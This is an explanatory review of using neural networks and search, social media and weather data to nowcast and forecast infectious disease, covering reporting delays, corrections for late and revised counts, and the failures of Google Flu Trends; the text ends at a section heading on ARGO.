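# Reliability of deep learning for infectious-disease surveillance from search-engine, social media and weather data

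## What official disease surveillance reports and what a model could add

In official surveillance, a public health authority routinely collects case, clinic-visit, laboratory or hospital counts. Agencies use the counts to see where an infection is spreading and how much harm it does, and influenza surveillance also guides updates to the vaccine. A patient who sees a doctor today typically enters the published total one to two weeks later, and the agency may revise that total afterwards.

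Since the late 2000s, researchers have tried to fill this gap with outside signals, data that the health system does not produce, such as search-engine queries, social media posts and weather records. Many recent attempts feed these signals into neural networks, a family of computer models also called deep learning. Researchers hope to estimate how much disease there is now, before the official count is complete, and how much there will be in the coming weeks. The usefulness of these estimates depends on what the official count measures and how late it arrives.

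### From symptoms to a published count

If a child in South Korea caught influenza in 2017, the parents might have waited a day or two before going to a clinic. The doctor would then have needed time to diagnose the illness, a laboratory perhaps longer to confirm it, and the clinic would have had to notify the authorities. *The Hand, Foot, and Mouth Disease Sentinel Surveillance System in South Korea* (Kim, Achangwa and colleagues, 2024) calls these the patient, doctor, laboratory and notification delays. The reporting delay is the sum of these four delays and the time the agency takes to compile and publish the data.

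*Predicting Infectious Disease Using Deep Learning and Big Data* (Chae, Kwon and Lee, 2018) describes how the clinic notified its local health centre, which reported to the city or provincial health office, which in turn reported to the national agency, at the time the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC). Many infections never enter this system because people with mild symptoms stay at home. *A profile of the online dissemination of national influenza surveillance data* (Cheng, Lau and colleagues, 2009) depicts the result as a "clinical iceberg", with each surveillance method capturing a different part.

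Who has to report a case depends on the country and the disease. Under mandatory reporting, every clinic and hospital that finds a case of a listed disease must notify the health authorities. In Korea, they had to do so without delay. For influenza and 21 other diseases, Korea instead used sentinel surveillance, in which only designated clinics report, and gave those clinics seven days. In the United States, state laws require doctors, hospitals and laboratories to report listed diseases to their health department, but the departments pass those cases on to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) voluntarily, according to CDC's *How We Conduct Case Surveillance*.

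Sentinel clinics mostly count influenza-like illness (ILI), defined as fever with a cough or sore throat, rather than confirmed influenza. Korea's network consisted of 200 volunteer clinics, half of them paediatric (Choi, Choi and Han, 2021, *Suggestion of a simpler and faster influenza-like illness surveillance system*). Each clinic submitted its numbers of ILI patients and total outpatients, and the national public health agency published the number of ILI patients per 1,000 outpatients. The US network works on the same principle but is far larger, with about 4,000 providers and more than 124 million visits in the 2024–25 season.

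The influenza-like illness (ILI) rate measures symptoms among people who went to certain clinics. It includes COVID-19 cases with a fever and a cough, and it misses many influenza infections. Choi and colleagues put the sensitivity of ILI for laboratory-confirmed influenza at 30–70%. Definitions also differ between countries and change over time. Korea sets the fever threshold at 38°C and the United States at 37.8°C. Since the 2021–22 season, the US definition has no longer excluded illnesses with a known cause other than influenza, according to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*. A model trained on US data from before and after that change is therefore learning to predict two slightly different quantities.

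Hospital-admission counts cover a narrower group of patients but are more reliable. Nearly all US acute-care hospitals, about 5,500 of them, must report weekly how many new patients they admitted with influenza confirmed by a laboratory at admission or in the previous 14 days. These counts miss everyone who recovered at home, but they directly measure the admissions that hospital planners need to prepare for.

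Chae and colleagues put the delay between an influenza report and its publication in Korea at around two weeks, and researchers often cite delays of this size as the reason for building a model. Chae and colleagues took the figure from Cheng and colleagues, who looked at 70 national influenza websites in the winter of 2008–09 and found an average delay of about two weeks, longer for laboratory data. It is therefore not a measurement of the Korean system in 2017. Choi and colleagues give one to two weeks from the patient's visit to the public announcement. The closest to a direct measurement is for another sentinel disease, hand, foot and mouth disease. Kim and colleagues found that its mean lag from report to publication was 1.80 weeks in 2017, with wide variation from week to week. Two weeks was thus a reasonable round number for the time, if slightly high.

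Automated reporting might have shortened the delay. KCDC had been piloting it since 2015, but by 2017 only 2.3% of medical organisations took part. The others stayed with the conventional system, in which reports could arrive late or not at all.

The delay has since shrunk. For hand, foot and mouth disease it was about one week by 2020. KCDC's successor, the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency (질병관리청), now releases its ILI rate six days after the week ends. 질병관리청's *2025-2026절기 인플루엔자 유행주의보 해제* (2026), a notice dated Friday 15 May, gave the rate for 3 to 9 May, and *독감 다시 기승…지난해보다 입원 환자 ‘2배’* (김, 2026) reported the figure for the last week of October on the same timetable. A doctor's visit therefore takes six to twelve days to appear in the statistics, depending on the day of the week. CDC has a similar schedule, with reports due on Tuesday and publication on Friday, though holidays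 can delay it. The figures for the week ending 21 November 2026 came out on 30 November, after Thanksgiving. CDC gets some data faster, since about 83% of US emergency departments send it their records, often within 24 hours. A model that in 2017 might have given an agency its figures two weeks sooner has less to offer where official reporting has sped up.

### Why searches, posts and weather might carry earlier information

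A person with a fever may search for the symptoms online the same evening and see a doctor two days later, or never. The search company has the query immediately. Social media posts about being ill are usually available quickly too, and both sources include people the official count misses. Chae and colleagues used daily search volumes from Naver, which handled about 86% of Korean health searches in 2017, and the number of tweets that mentioned each disease.

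Weather data describe conditions that affect how people will infect one another next week, but they don't show who is ill today. Temperature and humidity affect how some infections spread, and for diseases such as malaria and dengue they also affect the mosquitoes. In the Korean data, malaria cases clustered in the summer, and temperature helped explain them.

An outside signal can be early because it moves before clinic visits do, as when people search before they see a doctor, or because it moves at the same time as clinic visits but reaches the analyst sooner. Choi and colleagues compared prescriptions of fever and cough medicines with Korean ILI rates for 2014–2018 and found a strong correlation in every season, but the prescriptions neither led nor lagged the clinic reports. Their value would therefore lie entirely in quick delivery. Korea's prescription-checking system processes each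 entry in under a second. If the agency speeds up its own reporting, this kind of signal loses its advantage, while a signal that precedes clinic visits keeps some of it.

### Nowcasting, forecasting and outbreak detection

Researchers use the same data for three tasks. A nowcast estimates the current or most recent level of disease before the official count is complete. A forecast predicts the level in the coming days or weeks. Outbreak detection means deciding whether something unusual has begun and raising an alarm if it has.

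On 30 November 2026, for example, the newest official US data described the week ending 21 November. An estimate for the week ending 28 November, which was already over, would have been a nowcast. CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) also included a forecast from FluSight, the agency's forecasting programme, of between 10,900 and 41,400 new influenza admissions in the week ending 12 December. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, which illustrates how uncertain a forecast can be even three weeks beyond the data.

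Detecting an outbreak requires a threshold. For the 2025–26 season, CDC set its national ILI baseline at 3.1% of visits, the average for quiet weeks in the three preceding seasons plus two standard deviations. Korea used a threshold of 9.1 ILI patients per 1,000 and lifted its influenza alert in May 2026 after three weeks at or below that level. Analysts judge forecasts by how close they are to the outcome, but they judge alarms by how often they are false and how late they come in a real outbreak, so a model can be good at one task and poor at the other. A new disease also has no past data on which to train a model.

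### Neural networks and the baseline they have to beat

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. Each unit multiplies its inputs x, such as yesterday's searches and last week's temperature, by adjustable weights w, adds a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed curve f, so its output is y = f(w·x + b). The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next, and a "deep" network has several layers. Training repeatedly compares the network's output with past disease counts and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type common in this field, processes a series one step at a time and carries information from earlier steps forward.

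Chae and colleagues built networks with four inner layers of 32 units each. The plain version has over 3,000 weights between those layers alone, and they had 341 days of data to set them with. A model with so many weights can match its training data closely and still predict the following month poorly. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on test data, a stretch of the record that plays no part in building the model. Of their 569 days, Chae and colleagues used 341 for training, 114 for validation (picking the best version during training) and 114 for the test. They predicted chickenpox, scarlet fever and malaria seven days ahead. They left out influenza, although its two-week delay had been their example of the problem, because sentinel clinics supplied only weekly figures.

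For chickenpox, the ten best plain networks had an average error about 24% below that of ARIMA, a standard statistical method for time series. That percentage depends as much on the choice of comparison method as on the networks. Chae and colleagues left out the simplest comparison, a persistence baseline, which forecasts by repeating the latest reported value and needs no outside data or training.

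Korea's rates of influenza-like illness (ILI) for four weeks of April and May 2026 were 10.1, 6.9, 8.1 and 6.9 per 1,000. A simple baseline that forecasts each week's rate as the previous week's would have had errors of 3.2, 1.2 and 1.2, an average of about 1.9. A neural network with an average error of 2.0 over the same three weeks would have added nothing. With a longer reporting delay, the baseline must use an older rate, which usually makes it less accurate.

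The persistence baseline is harder to beat than it looks, because the level of an infection strongly resembles the previous week's. But it is always too low when an epidemic takes off and too high after the peak. Health agencies most need help in those weeks, and a model's average performance over a whole year, most of it quiet, can hide how it did in them.

### What "reliable" means

An agency needs more from a model than accuracy on past data. For surveillance, a model is reliable if it passes four tests.

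A useful model must be more accurate than a simple baseline on data that was not used to develop it, for the place and number of weeks ahead that a health agency cares about. It must also be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often things happen. If it gives a 95% prediction interval every week, about 95 in 100 of those ranges should contain the true value. A hospital that plans for the upper end of the range depends more on calibration than on the central estimate.

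The model must stay accurate when conditions change. The best-known failure is Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from search queries and looked very accurate at first, then went badly wrong. Upheaval can also disrupt official data. Kim and colleagues compared monthly reports from Korea's hand, foot and mouth clinics with national insurance records, and the correlation fell from 0.99 in 2019 to 0.70 in 2020, when COVID-19 arrived, before recovering to 0.97 in 2022. For a model trained on the earlier years, both the disease and the count would have changed at the same time.

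Finally, the estimate must be available when needed. The outside data must arrive on time every week, and someone must run the model and notice when it breaks. Korea's official surveillance system for hand, foot and mouth disease sets a fairly high technical standard, with no suspensions from 2017 to 2022. However, turnover among the officers responsible for it was 260% in 2022, and they had no regular training.

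### Supplementing and replacing

Chae and colleagues write that models like theirs can supplement existing surveillance and eliminate its reporting delays. The second claim goes too far, because the official count arrives as late as before. A model gives the agency an estimate to use in the meantime, which can be very useful, but the agency still needs the official count to check how accurate the estimate was.

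A model of this kind does not correct the other weaknesses of official data, such as under-detection of cases. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced public health surveillance* (Mendes, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) lists under-detection, along with delay, among the problems that artificial intelligence could address, but a network trained on reported cases learns to predict only reported cases. If clinics miss half of all infections, even an excellent model will predict only the half they find.

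Replacing official surveillance would lose information that search queries do not contain. In the week ending 21 November 2026, US public health laboratories subtyped 567 influenza A viruses, of which 560 were the seasonal strain A(H1N1)pdm09 and one was A(H5), the bird flu subtype. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their prescription data also lack information about the virus and the severity of the illness, and they propose the data only as a complement to the existing system. A neural network depends on that system even more, because without new official counts nobody could retrain it or find out that it had stopped working.

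## Correcting official counts that arrive late, incomplete or revised

A neural network for disease surveillance takes recent official counts as input and is trained to predict past counts, so faults in the counts affect both its input and its training. Suppose hospitals have so far reported three-quarters of last week's admissions. A network trained on complete figures will respond to the shortfall as it would to a real decline, and its forecast will be too low. A network trained on first-published figures will learn to predict those figures, which are also too low. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) argues more generally that models trained to extrapolate delayed surveillance data remain tied to the same late and possibly distorted observations.

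An official count can have four faults. It may be late, leaving no figure yet for the week of interest. The agency may revise it because the first figure was incomplete or wrong. It may leave out infections that nobody reports. Its meaning may also change, because the authorities alter the reporting rules or doctors start testing more or fewer patients.

Most revisions raise a count, but some lower it. New Zealand's count of COVID-19 admissions for 2025 rose when late records came in and fell when officials decided that an admission was unrelated to the virus. Plank, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*, modelled these data every week without knowing in advance how large or frequent the revisions would be.

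### The reporting triangle

To correct for late reports, analysts arrange the data in a reporting triangle. Each row is a week of hospital admission, and each column is the number of weeks before the records arrived. The table gives an invented example for a country that publishes weekly and has complete figures after four more weeks.

| Week of admission | First release | 1 week later | 2 weeks later | 3 weeks later | 4 weeks later | Reported so far | Estimated final count |
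|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 90 | 36 | 18 | 6 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 480 | 96 | 38 | 19 | | 633 | 639 |
| 3 | 525 | 105 | 42 | | | 672 | 700 |
| 4 | 570 | 114 | | | | 684 | 760 |
| 5 | 600 | | | | | 600 | 800 |

Anyone who looked only at the reports so far would conclude that admissions had peaked in week 4. But week 5 has had less time to fill up. In week 1, the only complete row, 75% of the admissions were in the first release, 90% had arrived a week later, 96% after two weeks and 99% after three. If those shares are typical, the correction is a division:

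estimated final count = count so far ÷ usual share reported by now

This gives 684 ÷ 0.90 = 760 admissions for week 4 and 600 ÷ 0.75 = 800 for week 5, so admissions are still rising.

*Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations* (Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle, 2026) applies a version of this method to German hospital admissions with severe acute respiratory infections (SARI). This version fills the empty cells one at a time, so it can also use incomplete rows. In the example, the reports for weeks 1 to 4 that arrived one week late total 405, and the first releases for those weeks total 2,025. The ratio is 0.2, so week 5 should gain about 0.2 × 600 = 120 records in the next release. The same calculation then fills the next column. Wolffram and colleagues took their ratios from the latest 15 weeks so that the correction could follow gradual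 changes in reporting speed.

The German figures come from about 70 hospitals. The Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, publishes them each Thursday for the week that ended on Sunday. The first release contains about 75% of the admissions on average, and changes after three weeks are negligible. For the same infections, *Development and implementation of a nowcasting method for the syndromic surveillance* found slightly faster reporting, with a median of 79.4% in the first week and 95.1% by the second.

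The date an agency assigns to each case also affects how incomplete its recent figures are. *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* (Amaral, Wolffram and colleagues, 2025) explains that in late 2021, Germany's main COVID-19 hospitalisation rate counted each patient under the day the local health authority had registered the infection. If the authority registered a case on 1 November and the patient went into hospital on 12 November, the admission counted towards 1 November. The figure for that day would have stayed incomplete for at least 11 days even if every hospital had reported instantly. Germany based severe public restrictions on this rate, according to *On the assessment of the ability of measurements, nowcasts, and forecasts*.

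### Why holidays upset the correction

An error in the assumed share produces an error in the estimated total. If the 600 admissions in the first release were really 90% of the total, the true count is 600 ÷ 0.90 = 667, and the estimate of 800 is 20% too high. If they were only 60%, the true count is 1,000 and the estimate is 20% too low.

The first of these errors can occur at Christmas, because the Robert Koch Institute publishes no SARI data between Christmas and New Year. Admissions from the week that ended on Sunday 22 December 2024 would normally have appeared four days later, on Thursday the 26th. The next regular release date was 2 January, which gave hospitals eleven days to send their records. A first figure published that late should be about as complete as an ordinary second figure, which is 90% complete in the example. A program that treats it as an ordinary first figure will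 divide by 0.75 instead of 0.9 and overestimate admissions by 20%.

The missing release can also distort the corrections for later weeks. Suppose 15 past weeks each had 600 admissions in the first release and 120 more a week later, a ratio of 0.2. If one of them was instead a Christmas week, with nothing in the first release and all 720 a week later, the ratio rises to 2,400 ÷ 8,400, or 0.29. For a January week with 600 admissions in its first release, the program then predicts 171 late reports instead of 120. Wolffram and colleagues avoided this by deleting any row that had no first release.

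Both mistakes push the estimate up, and nowcasts in live use have erred in that direction. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) evaluated a system that ran eight models on SARI admissions and visits to general practitioners for respiratory infections. The nowcasts were convincing overall, but some models were biased upwards in early January because of the Christmas break. A false rise is especially unhelpful then, because hospitals are watching for the winter peak. Public holiday dates are known in advance, so programmers can easily include them in the models.

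### Statistical nowcasting

More elaborate statistical methods estimate the final counts and the reporting delays together, and allow both to vary between places and over time. *A Powerful Modelling Framework for Nowcasting and Forecasting COVID-19 and Other Diseases* (2019) models the total eventually reported in each region and, separately, how that total is spread over the weeks of delay. *Joint Bayesian Nowcasting of Severe Acute Respiratory Illness and COVID‐19 Positives* extends the approach to two linked counts in Brazil: all patients with severe respiratory illness, and those among them who test positive for COVID-19. It gives the positive cases their own pattern of delay and prevents their estimated number from exceeding the estimated total.

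Such corrections can reveal that cases are rising when the raw counts show a decline. This happened with severe respiratory infections in the Brazilian state of Paraná, where the model in *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) captured an increase that the uncorrected reports missed. In the 2017 season, it detected the start of epidemic activity after one week, compared with three weeks for the official data. This result covers only one season in one state, but the model gained those two weeks using only reports the authorities already had.

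Wolffram and colleagues measured how much nowcasts improve forecasts. They gave three forecasting models, one of them a neural network, four versions of the recent German data: the uncorrected figures, the figures without the latest week, the nowcasts, and the final figures, which were not available at the time. The models forecast better with nowcasts than with uncorrected figures or without the latest week, mainly one or two weeks ahead. At three and four weeks, one of the statistical models did slightly better when the latest week was left out.

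The comparison with the final figures is the most useful for judging outside signals. Using final figures for the recent weeks instead of nowcasts would have improved the forecasts only slightly, and at some horizons it made the neural network's forecasts slightly worse. Wolffram and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty in the nowcasts widened the network's prediction intervals, which had been somewhat too narrow. In a country where three-quarters of reports arrive within days and nearly all within three weeks, a simple correction removes most of the harm that late reporting does to forecasts. To be worth adding there, search queries or social media posts would have to help predict what happens next.

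### Neural networks that learn revision patterns

During the first year of COVID-19, revisions were larger and less regular than they are for German hospital admissions. Kamarthi, Rodríguez and Prakash (2021), in *Back2Future*, saved weekly copies of 21 data series for the 50 US states, including deaths, tests, hospital figures, movement data from mobile phones and symptom surveys on Facebook. They defined the revision error as

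|value published so far − final value| ÷ final value

If four successive releases give the figure for one week as 223, 236, 236 and finally 404, the error at the third release is (404 − 236) ÷ 404, or about 42%. For half of the series, the first value differed from the final one by at least 32% on average. Death counts were among the more stable series, with an average error of about 5%, and took around three weeks to settle.

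The digital series had an average error of 108%. A few extreme cases can inflate such an average, and the series did not include search queries. Still, the finding is evidence against the common assumption that data from phones and websites are final once they arrive. A developer using such a signal needs to save its early versions too.

Back2Future is an add-on that corrects the output of an existing forecasting model. It first compares how each series in each state was revised in the past and links those with similar histories. A recurrent network, a relative of the LSTM, then processes each history release by release and passes information between linked series, so that the treatment of a new figure can draw on what happened to similar ones. A second recurrent network processes the forecasting model's own past predictions, along with deaths as first reported and as later revised. From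 all this the program calculates a correction γ between −1 and 1:

corrected forecast = (1 + γ) × original forecast

With γ = 0.05, a forecast of 200 deaths becomes 210. Kamarthi and colleagues retrained the program from scratch every week on the data available by then.

They tested the method on five leading models from the US COVID-19 forecast hub, using forecasts of deaths in the first half of 2021. It reduced the average error by about 7%. The abstract reports reductions of 6.65% to 11.24%, but the detailed results for forecasts two and four weeks ahead range from 3.3% to 10.3%. The hub's ensemble was already the most accurate model, and so the one an agency would most likely use. Its error fell by about 5% at two weeks and 4% at four. These gains are modest, though deaths were revised so little that there was not much to correct.

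The improvement does seem to come from the revision histories, because two simpler networks without them made almost all the forecasts worse. However, all four alternatives that Kamarthi and colleagues tried were neural networks. They didn't test dividing by the usual share, so their results don't show that a health agency needs a neural network for this job.

Back2Future reached its full benefit after about six weeks of revision data, which would be valuable in a new epidemic. In one week of June 2020, when the first national figure for deaths was off by 48%, it moved some of the ensemble's predictions up to 74% closer to the final count. Kamarthi and colleagues used data from that period to tune the program, so this result is weaker evidence than those from 2021. *Improving Epidemic Analyses with Privacy-Preserving Integration of Sensitive Data* (2025) tested another neural method on data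 from Bogotá. The method's nowcasts were closer to the final counts than those of an LSTM, especially for the latest weeks, but it performed best using sensitive data with no privacy protection.

### Keeping the data as first reported

All these methods learn from the difference between early and final figures. If an agency overwrites its early figures, that difference can't be fully recovered. Even the simple German method needs saved copies of the figures from about 30 past weeks. It uses half of them to estimate the usual shares and the other half to measure how far off its corrections would have been, which gives the prediction interval.

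The Robert Koch Institute's public archive of these copies begins on 28 September 2023. Wolffram and colleagues could reconstruct national totals back to early 2023 from old PDF reports, but not the figures for each age group, so they had to assume that reports for small children and for people over 80 arrive at the same pace. Probably as a result, their prediction intervals for the age groups were much too narrow in the two most recent weeks. The short archive also limited their test to one season.

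Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, examined revisions to COVID-19 admissions data from 52 US states and territories in 2024–25. For 18% of the forecasts, the latest figure available at the time was later revised by more than a quarter, and it stayed within 1% for only 20%. The holiday season was especially prone to revisions. Testing a model on the final figures gives it information that real forecasters lacked, which can make it look more accurate than it is.

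### Interruptions in US reporting

The US record of influenza hospital admissions is short and has a gap. Reporting became mandatory for all hospitals in February 2022, according to *Forecasting Influenza Hospitalizations Using a Bayesian Hierarchical Nonlinear Model with Discrepancy* (2024). The requirement lapsed on 30 April 2024. Reporting of COVID-19 and influenza admissions was voluntary from 1 May, according to a notice on CDC's *Hospital Occupancy* page. Axios' *Turning point* (2024) reported that CDC would leave influenza admissions out of its reports for the rest of the season. On 10 May, CDC switched the admissions data on its respiratory illness pages to RESP-NET, a smaller sentinel network.

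Mandatory reporting returned on 1 November 2024, six months after it had ended. CDC's *NHSN Hospital Respiratory Data* (2024) describes the new rules, which also made reporting of respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) compulsory and changed the age groups. Indian Health Service hospitals were required to report for the first time. CDC also listed psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals as weekly reporters, but guidance from CMS, the federal agency that enforces the requirement, exempted them from weekly reporting.

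Counts are harder to correct when some hospitals stop reporting than when reports arrive late. Suppose hospitals admit 10,000 influenza patients a week and half of the hospitals stop reporting. If the remaining hospitals admit half of the patients, the count drops to 5,000, and dividing by 0.5 restores the right number. But if mainly small hospitals stop reporting, the rest might admit 80% of the patients. The count is then 8,000, and dividing by 0.5 gives 16,000, 60% too high. To correct the count more accurately, an analyst has to know which hospitals stopped reporting and how many patients they usually admit.

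Developers sometimes fill gaps in official counts with data from another source. To build a long series of RSV admissions for South Carolina, *Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts* (2026) used the state's hospital records before 28 September 2024 and CDC data from then on. This is reasonable, but if the two sources count RSV patients differently, the model will treat the difference as a change in RSV activity.

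In autumn 2025, national publication stopped altogether. The federal government shut down at the start of October, and many CDC staff who monitor respiratory illness were furloughed, according to WTOP's *CDC data blackout during shutdown raising flu season concerns* (2025). The last influenza report before the shutdown covered the week ending 20 September, as Becker's Hospital Review noted in *Experts concerned about limited disease surveillance heading into virus season*. The next update came on 14 November, with data up to 8 November, according to the same outlet's *ED flu visits rise in children*. The day before that update, the newest national figures were almost eight weeks old. Wastewater measurements, which track viruses in sewage, had still not been updated by 18 November, Axios reported in *Health data staggers back post-shutdown* (2025).

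A persistence baseline would have repeated September's figures throughout the blackout, and a neural network that relied on recent official counts would have done little better. Data from outside official reporting remained available, and the pharmacy chain Walgreens launched its own tracker for influenza and COVID-19. A model based on such data would have been unusually valuable in October 2025, but nobody could have checked it against current national counts. The blackout did limited damage to influenza forecasting. Admissions began to rise only in mid-November and peaked in the last week of December, according to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), and FluSight began collecting forecasts on 22 November.

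The gap in CDC reporting during the October 2025 government shutdown is hard to see in today's data because the missing weeks have since been filled in. CDC now has a report for the week ending 4 October, for example, although it was due during the shutdown. A model tested on the current series will therefore appear to have had fresh figures every week. Only an archive of the data as first reported shows that no new figures were available during the shutdown.

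### Faults that more data cannot repair

Analysts can correct for late reports and revisions because the final count eventually arrives. They can then compare it with their estimate and adjust the method. Each additional season of saved provisional counts makes the next correction more reliable.

Unreported infections have no final count to compare with. An official count of 500 cases could mean 1,000 infections with half reported, or 5,000 with one in ten reported. Plank and colleagues explain that they cannot distinguish between such possibilities with their New Zealand data, so they set the reported share to 100% and interpret their results as infections that will eventually be reported, rather than all infections. This works well enough for forecasting reported cases as long as the true share stays about the same. But if doctors test half as many patients from one month to the next, the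 count will fall as though the epidemic were ending. More years of the same reports would not reveal the true share, which has to be estimated from a different kind of data, such as a survey that tests a random sample of people whether or not they feel ill.

Changes in reporting rules can sometimes be corrected. If an agency runs the old and new systems side by side for a few weeks, and the old one counts 500 cases where the new one counts 600, analysts can multiply the old series by 1.2 and train a model on the whole record. The United States had no such overlap in 2024, although hospitals that kept reporting voluntarily could provide a partial link. Without an overlap, a developer can still mark the date of the change in the model's input, but the network needs a fair amount of data under the new rules to learn the new level.

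## Choosing and checking search-query data

To estimate influenza from searches, a developer chooses queries, obtains their weekly frequencies, puts these on a stable scale and aligns them with the official counts. The developer then fits a regression or neural network to estimate how much illness usually accompanies a given amount of searching. That relation shifts as people and search engines change, so the developer must keep re-estimating it. Google Flu Trends is the best-known system of this kind. Its developers carried out the early steps on a huge scale but neglected to keep re-estimating the relation.

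### From a query to a model input

Woo, Cho and colleagues, in *Estimating Influenza Outbreaks Using Both Search Engine Query Data and Social Media*, worked with Daum, then South Korea's second-largest search portal. They couldn't see its search logs, so they guessed what people typed. They started with six words for influenza and added words that often appeared near them in tweets and blogs. They also added symptoms from official definitions and from doctors, and search engines' suggestions for "flu". After they removed duplicates, 152 queries remained. Daum gave them each query's weekly volume as a share of all searches that week.

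A query's share of all searches is more useful than its raw count because total search volume changes. If flu searches rise from 1,000 to 1,100 a week while all searches rise from 1 million to 1.2 million, the flu share falls from 0.10% to 0.09%.

Woo and colleagues then compared the official ILI rates with searches from the same week, the week before and two weeks before. They chose among the queries using the lasso, a form of regression that penalizes large weights, so that queries contributing little get a weight of zero. It kept 36 of the 152. They had set aside the last nine months of data for testing, which covered a single influenza season. In that period, the correlation between their estimates and the ILI rate was 0.956. The largest weight went to "new flu symptoms". "New flu" is a name that became popular in Korea during the 2009 pandemic, so such a query may become less useful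 as memory of the pandemic fades.

News coverage can also distort data from short lists. *Forecasting influenza in Hong Kong with Google search queries* (Xu, Gel and colleagues, 2017) used 13 terms in English and Chinese, including "avian flu" and "h7n9", a bird flu strain. Hardly anyone who searched for either term can have had bird flu. The researchers knew that media interest could distort their data, which is one reason they combined the searches with past ILI rates and weather.

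Researchers inside Google can avoid picking queries one by one. In *Compressing Search with Language Models*, Mulc and Steele (2024) used a language model to convert each query into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for queries with similar meanings. They multiplied each list by the number of searches for that query and added the results into one summary per week. Misspellings and synonyms then count towards the same meaning. They report estimates of US flu rates as good as or better than those of methods that also use past official counts. But the approach needs the search logs, and it still depends on sick people continuing to search in much the same way.

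### Queries that share influenza's season

Correlation is the obvious way to choose queries, but it can easily mislead when there are many candidates. In the United States, influenza rises in late autumn, peaks in winter and fades in spring, and so does interest in winter sports. A query about basketball can therefore follow the rate of influenza-like illness (ILI) closely for years without any connection to illness, and it will still rise every winter whether influenza comes early, late or hardly at all.

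The number of candidate queries makes this worse. If only one unrelated query in 100,000 happened to match the influenza record, 50 million queries would give 500 accidental matches, far more than a model needs.

Some search queries correlate with influenza only because both are seasonal. A developer can expose many of these queries by first subtracting the average seasonal pattern from both the search and influenza data. If a query is about illness, weeks with more influenza than usual for the time of year should still have more searches than usual. An out-of-season outbreak, when one occurs, is an even better test.

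### Google Flu Trends, 2008–2015

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008. Its engineers had counted the 50 million most common US queries week by week from 2003 and divided each count by all searches in the same place. They then tried every query, on its own, as a predictor of the ILI rate in each of nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million models of the form

logit(I) = α · logit(Q) + ε

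Here I is the share of doctor visits that are for ILI, Q is the share of searches that use the query, α is the weight to be fitted and ε is the error. The logit of a share p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds. With α = 1, doubling the odds that a search uses the query doubles the estimated odds that a visit is for ILI.

The engineers ranked the queries by how well their estimates correlated with ILI in weeks left out of the fitting, averaged over the regions. They summed the top-ranked queries and kept 45, the number that gave the best combined fit. "High school basketball" was among the topics in the top 100 but not in the final 45. They then fitted one formula to 128 weeks of data from nine regions (1,152 data points) and used it for the whole country. Over 42 later weeks, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official rates, and they were available one to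 two weeks before CDC's.

Within months, a new influenza virus, A(H1N1), reached the United States in the spring of 2009, and Flu Trends missed the first wave. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) reported in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* that the national Flu Trends estimate peaked at 1.5% of visits, while the official figure reached 2.7%. Over the whole wave, Flu Trends detected about 3% of the illness above the normal seasonal level.

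Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, a study by Google and CDC staff, found a correlation of only 0.29 for that wave, even after leaving out two weeks of intense media coverage. They report that searches about complications of influenza, such as "bronchitis" and the common misspelling "pnumonia", made up 48% of the model's query volume, while searches about influenza symptoms made up 8%. During the pandemic, people searched less for bronchitis and pneumonia than expected from the ILI rate.

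Google replaced the model in September 2009. The new one used about 160 queries, and those about influenza symptoms made up 69% of the search volume. Its estimates for the first wave had a correlation of 0.95 with official data, but the training data included that wave, so this figure measures fit rather than predictive accuracy.

In the winter of 2012/13, Flu Trends instead overestimated flu. It put the national peak at 10.6% of visits, while the official figure peaked three weeks earlier at 6.1%. The overestimation had begun before that winter. A 2014 paper found that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Over the period the paper tested, Flu Trends had an average error of 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple projection from older CDC counts and the time of year.

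Google conceded the overestimate. Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, explains that the company had retrained the original model only once a year and had not used CDC data during the season. A new US model, introduced for the 2014/15 season, did use CDC data during the season. It had run for less than a year when Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) that it would close the public website and instead supply data to CDC and to research groups in New York and Boston. According to MobiHealthNews' *Google Flu Trends website shuts down*, Google told a reporter that the decision did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data.

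### Why the estimates went wrong

Poor query choice best explains why Google Flu Trends missed the influenza outbreak of spring 2009. The model relied largely on searches about winter complications, which gave it little information in spring, when people searched differently. A 2014 critique described the first version as part flu detector and part winter detector.

This explanation is less convincing for 2011–2013, when most of the queries were about influenza. For those years the critics suspected changes to the search service. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Someone who typed "fever" might then search for influenza as well, and the extra search would raise the model's estimate of illness. Searches for flu treatments and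 for how to tell a cold from flu did closely follow the model's errors, and the timing of the changes also fits. Still, the evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the queries and outsiders couldn't check which had risen.

Media attention, the popular explanation at the time, could account for a spike during the alarming headlines of the 2012/13 season, but not for two years of overestimates. The critics also argued that the model had coped with earlier scares, including bird flu in 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic, but this argument is weaker than it seems because Google had trained the model on data from both.

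Any of these faults would have mattered less if Google had compared the estimates with new CDC figures and adjusted the weights as the season went on. When the critics combined Flu Trends with older CDC counts and corrected it continually, the average error fell to 0.23 percentage points, lower than for either source alone, so the searches still contained useful information about influenza. It is impossible to say how much each fault contributed without the queries, but failing to re-estimate the weights let the other faults persist and is the easiest for a developer to avoid.

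### ARGO: refitting every week

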